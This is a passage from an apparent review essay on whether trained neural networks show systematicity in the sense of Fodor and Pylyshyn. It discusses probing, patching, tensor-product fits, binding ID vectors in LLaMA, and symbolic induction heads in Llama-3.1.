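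A network that reasons systematically only when it writes might be a good model of people if they also needed words to reason systematically. But it would not explain the systematic thoughts that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to animals without language.

### What good behaviour can establish

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, and they expected it of any network that implements a Classical system. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore object that the 2023 study would not have met the 1988 challenge even if its network had matched people perfectly, because the study did not explain why minds are systematic.

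This objection is right about a single network, but Lake and Baroni also offered a possible explanation, that systematicity comes from incentive and practice. If practice reliably made ordinary networks systematic, we could expect systematic minds wherever there was enough practice, and connectionists would have the kind of mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn said they lacked. The retests weaken this explanation because networks with a great deal of practice still failed on some combinations, even of familiar rules. Willkomm and colleagues suggest testing whether broader practice would remove these failures or only shift them to other combinations.

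We can learn more about a particular network from its failures than from its successes. If a network can handle all the parts of a question but consistently gets even one such question wrong, it does not apply its rules in general. A high score shows only that the network does well on questions like those in the test. The 2023 network had a perfect score, but it made mistakes when the question was changed. Hadley's grades of novelty help researchers choose harder questions, but no finite set of questions can cover every combination.

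Success on enough new combinations makes some explanations very unlikely. For example, no list could contain the answers to questions about thousands of freshly generated languages. But success doesn't show whether a network binds vectors to roles or builds sentence-like expressions, since either kind of network should understand "Mary loves John" if it understands "John loves Mary". Willkomm and colleagues regard behavioural tests as weaker evidence than recovering a grammar from the network's internal states and showing that the grammar accounts for the network's answers.

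## What has been found inside trained networks

Correct answers show that a network can handle "Mary loves John", but not how it does so. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical account of how this works, the representations of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts, and these parts cause the processing that follows. Researchers can check this much more directly in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can record and change any activity in the network.

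Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic performance on a task (behavioural systematicity) from systematicity in the representations behind that performance (representational systematicity). They point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematic representations, whereas most modern tests measure only behaviour. A network that passed a well-designed test without systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge, while the success of a network that had them would be what Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

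Vegner and colleagues also doubt that the common tests are well designed. Many require only Hadley's weak or quasi grade. In SCAN, even networks trained on 2% of the commands had usually seen the simpler test commands several times inside longer ones. COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas, does require familiar words in new roles. But when other researchers changed the notation of the formulas without changing their meaning, the same networks did much better on new sentence structures, so their earlier failures were partly due to notation. Vegner and colleagues think better of a later version called SLOG. They add that nobody knows exactly which sentences were in the training text of large language models, so nobody can be sure that a word is in a new position.

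### Reading a vector and changing it

One way to study a network's vectors is to guess what structure they encode, such as which word is first, second and third, and train a small model to reproduce the vectors from that information alone. A simpler method, called probing, is to train a classifier to read a single property from a vector, such as whether a sentence is passive.

Reading a property from a vector doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network's output is 2a + 0b, where a and b are the activities of two units, and b is 1 for passive sentences and 0 for active ones. A probe could identify every passive sentence from b, although b has no effect on the output. Vegner and colleagues cite a study in which probes recovered properties that were just random noise in the data.

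The second method is to change the vector and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the toy network, raising a from 1 to 3 raises the output from 2 to 6, while changing b has no effect. Researchers often make the change by patching, which means running the network on another input and copying part of its activity into the original run.

The Classical view suggests using these methods to ask whether the same part recurs in different contexts, whether it causes the output, and whether the mechanism works whatever items fill the roles. The answer to all three questions could be yes for a network without parts that lie side by side, so such a network might have a language of thought in Aydede's sense but not in Fodor and McLaughlin's.

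### Tensor products in recurrent networks

Smolensky designed his tensor products by hand. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen, Smolensky and colleagues looked for them in networks that had learned their own codes. In each network, an encoder read up to six digits one at a time and compressed them into a vector, and a decoder produced an output from that vector. The team trained the networks on 40,000 sequences.

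They then fitted tensor products to the encoder's vectors. The digits were the fillers, and the researchers had to guess the roles. They tried using a digit's position from the left, its position from the right, or both. They also tried giving every digit the same role, which produces a "bag of words", a code that records which items are present but not their order. The fitting procedure learned the vectors for digits and roles, along with one table of weights that converted the result into the encoder's format.

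They tested each fit by removing the encoder and giving the fitted vectors to the original decoder without further training. The table shows how often the decoder still produced the right output.

| Task | Output for 4 3 6 5 1 3 | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4 3 6 5 1 3 | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse | 3 1 5 6 3 4 | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
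| Alternate between the two ends | 4 3 3 1 6 5 | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort | 1 3 3 4 5 6 | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

For the first three tasks, which depend on order, the networks learned codes that tensor products matched almost perfectly. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, a bag of words matched the codes nearly as well as anything else. The networks seem to have learned structure only when the task required it.

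None of the proposed roles matched the encoders and decoders that read and wrote in both directions at once. These networks may have used roles nobody had thought of, or they may have had no consistent structure. They were also less accurate, at 83%.

The results were weaker for real sentences. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues examined four networks that other groups had trained for purposes such as judging film reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained classifiers on the networks' sentence codes and checked whether the fitted codes led to the same decisions. In three of four tasks, a bag of words worked about as well as codes with positions or grammatical trees. The exception was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, for a network called SPINN, fitted codes with tree positions led to the same decisions as the network's own codes 76%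 of the time, compared with 58% for a bag of words. Tests with carefully matched sentences showed some further sensitivity to structure, but the researchers concluded that it was weak.

For the digit networks, the first two questions have good answers. The fit uses one vector for the digit 3 wherever it occurs, and the decoder responds to the fitted code as it does to the original. The third question remains open, because there were only ten digits and each appeared in every position many times during training. The decoder might fail on a digit that had appeared only at the start of training sequences.

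Later work extended the method to transformers. McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, reported very close fits for small transformers that turned numerals into words, either in order or in reverse. McCoy and colleagues (2026) argue that the symbolic structure they found in trained networks is unlikely to have been innate, so networks must be able to learn it. Smolensky's original theory gave no reason to expect that they could.

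### Tags that link a person to a country

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, so it doesn't have to compress a whole passage into one vector, but it still has to record which words belong together. Feng and Steinhardt studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using short passages. For example, the model might read that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then have to name Bob's city. The link between Bob and Thailand holds only in this passage, so the model can't have stored it in its weights.

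Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to each word's own vector:

- vector at "Alice" = Alice + first person tag
- vector at "France" = France + first country tag
- vector at "Bob" = Bob + second person tag
- vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + second country tag

The model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his. Adding vectors would blend the words if the words shared one set of units, but here each word has its own set.

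If this is right, swapping the two country tags should move Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. To find the difference between the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors for the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first country. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the second tag minus the first. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". They did the same with the people's tags. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B, a language model released by Meta, still gave the answer that matched the original passage, adjusted for the model's general preference for some answers.

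| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the country tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the person tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change both by random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Either swap alone reverses the model's answers, but making both restores the original answers, as expected if the model is matching tags. Damage to the vectors would not explain this, because a second kind of damage would be unlikely to undo the first.

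The tags also recur across contexts. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in passages about three people with tags taken from elsewhere. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from a task with longer descriptions of people. Guessing would give 33%. The mechanism worked better in larger models, but in one question-answering task a model linked the items in another way.

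The tags are not discrete symbols. Mixtures of two tags often worked as tags too, and when Feng and Steinhardt moved one tag close to another, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Similarity between labels would not cause a Classical machine to confuse facts it had labelled 1 and 2. At least for the tags, these results fit the view that networks approximate symbol systems.

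Vegner and colleagues point out that the experiment does not test systematicity, because its sentences, such as "Alice lives in France", can't be sensibly reversed. A shared tag for "John" and "Mary" would record that they belong to the same fact, but not who loves whom. The model uses separate tags for people and countries, so it might also use separate tags for the person who loves and the person who is loved, but this experiment can't show that. A closer test of Fodor and Pylyshyn's example would swap the tags within "John loves Mary" and check whether the model then answered that Mary loves John.

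*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on ten tasks. It found that models do retrieve an item by its place in the order of the pairs, but that this becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. Models then supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word paired with it, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the answer.

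This makes the tags look less like a general solution to binding. Retrieval by order works in the same way for any pair of words, as a Classical rule would, but only where the order is clear. The lexical mechanism depends on which word the question mentions. A Classical theorist could reply that human memory is also worst for the middle of a list, and that a stored item can have structure even if there are several ways to find it. But the finding still counts against describing the whole process as a single operation that depends only on form.

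### From words to variables and back

Matching a person with a country requires no general rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined a task that does. The model saw two short sequences that followed a pattern and had to complete a third:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If it were ABB, the answer would be "ixe". The items were random fragments of words, so the model couldn't rely on having seen them together. Marcus had used such patterns in his experiments with infants. Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

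Yang and colleagues traced its answers to three groups of attention heads. A head is one set of queries, keys and values within a layer. In the example, they work as follows:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item with the two before it. The second "iac" matches the first one, so attention goes there. What the head mainly passes on is the position of the match, "first", and not the item "iac". The position serves as the variable A. In an ABB sequence, the match would be with the second item, and the head would pass on B.
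2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the prompt to the third item of each complete sequence. Both carry the variable A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
3. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the item that A stands for in the unfinished sequence, which is "ks", and the model outputs it.

Programmers call the last step indirection. The variable points to the place where the model has stored "ks" instead of containing "ks" itself.

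Yang and colleagues used patching to test for the variables. They paired the prompt above with a second one that swapped the first two items of every sequence: "ilege, iac, iac", "yi, ptest, ptest", "ixe, ks, …". The second prompt follows ABB, and its answer is also "ks". The third item of each complete sequence is the same in both prompts, but it is A in the first and B in the second. The researchers copied the activity of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head carries the variable, the model should now apply ABB to "ks, ixe" and answer "ixe". Copying a stored answer could not produce "ixe", because the answer to both prompts is "ks".

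They measured the effect by the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers:

effect = (new score for "ixe" − new score for "ks") − (old score for "ixe" − old score for "ks").

If the scores for "ixe" and "ks" were 3 and 8 before the change, and 7 and 4 after it, the effect would be (7 − 4) − (3 − 8) = 8. Fairly few heads had large effects, and they were in the expected layers. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

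This is stronger evidence for variables than a successful probe, because the heads cause the answer and the effect is specific to the rule. Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. The outputs were similar mainly when the variable was the same, even if the items differed, but they carried some trace of the particular item. The researchers therefore think that the model only approximates the three steps. They suggest that such traces might explain why a problem's content affects how well both language models and people reason.

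The mechanism handles a wide range of fillers, since A and B can be random fragments of words. But the rules involve only two variables and the relation of sameness, with no nesting and no distinction between agent and patient. Yang and colleagues found similar heads in tasks with letter patterns and verbal analogies, and in three of the four model families they examined. The results for GPT-2, the oldest family, were less clear.

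Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the networks acquired abstract reasoning by developing a form of symbol processing. They also think the results count against the claim that such machinery must be innate. The first conclusion is less well supported than the second, because switching off the heads shows that Llama needs them for this task, but another system might do the task differently.

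### The same network with different training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns so that they could control what each network had seen. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) had also found that a model with just two layers could learn this sort of abstract pattern.

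In the later steps, though, Li and Webb's transformers kept the last two items in separate directions of one vector and rotated the vector when the rule was ABA, rather than looking up the value of a variable. Suppose the output layer reads only the second direction. With "ks" in the first direction and "ixe" in the second, the network outputs "ixe" if it leaves the vector alone and "ks" if it rotates "ks" into the second direction. Similarly, a network can reverse "x loves y" by changing a whole tensor code at once, without first extracting either person.

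To measure how far a network relied on variables, Li and Webb averaged the activity at the third item over many ABA sequences, and did the same for ABB. They then changed the activity for a new ABA sequence:

new activity = old activity − average for ABA + average for ABB.

Their flip rate is the share of answers that switched to the other rule. The table gives each network's flip rate when the network first reached 95% accuracy.

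| Different items in training | Rules in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

Networks with very similar accuracy were therefore very different inside. In another experiment, some items appeared only as A during training and others only as B. When this was true of every item, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, yet accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed close to perfect. With a vocabulary of 100 items, such networks failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, because the networks had learned which items were usually A rather than the rule. The ordinary test could not detect this difference, so this is a clear case of the problem that worries Vegner and colleagues.

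A low flip rate shows only that this change at this position had no effect. The network might still have variables and represent the rule elsewhere. But the failures with reversed roles suggest that the measure detected a real property of the networks. Some networks with low rates, those with small vocabularies, later developed the symbolic mechanism if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

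The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, including the separation of queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. They also trained a network with no attention, which received all the items at once through separate input units. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. A similar network also reached 100% in a task like Feng and Steinhardt's, which required linking names to attributes. Nobody yet knows how these simpler networks implement the variables.

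Both sides can cite these results. Whether the same architecture developed variables depended on its training, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. But varied experience is now a plausible candidate for the mechanism they said connectionists lacked. It would explain why systematicity is common, if most minds encounter enough variety, but not how children become systematic from so few examples. The flip rate reached 100% only when a network was trained on at least 100,000 different examples of two very simple rules.

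### Structure that a network has but does not use

A network may represent the right structure and still fail to use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on problems with several hidden variables. Kobayashi's group could read the variables from the transformer's activity, but it failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

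Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a similar result for questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". Several families of language models often computed the right number internally and then gave a wrong answer. Connectionists can cite this as some evidence, from inside the network, that such mistakes are failures of performance. But it also makes it harder to claim that the network's processes are sensitive to structure, because in these cases a later process overrides the correct representation.

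Good performance can also hide a representation that is only roughly right. Vegner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It became excellent at predicting the next turn, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its behaviour included streets that don't exist. When they forced it to take detours, which a person with a sound map of the city could usually manage, it produced far fewer valid routes.

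A mechanism that researchers find in one task may not apply to another. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers have identified a group of attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Small changes to the grammar can disrupt this mechanism. The model may still give the right answer, because other heads may take over, but then the original description covers only part of how the model handles such sentences.

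The individual heads seem more general than the arrangements they belong to. Griffiths and colleagues report that similar components recur across tasks and languages, including heads that copy an item largely regardless of what it is. Such a head could help a network with Phillips's unfamiliar colour word "aka", but whether the network copies the word to the right place depends on the other heads, and therefore on what the network has learned.
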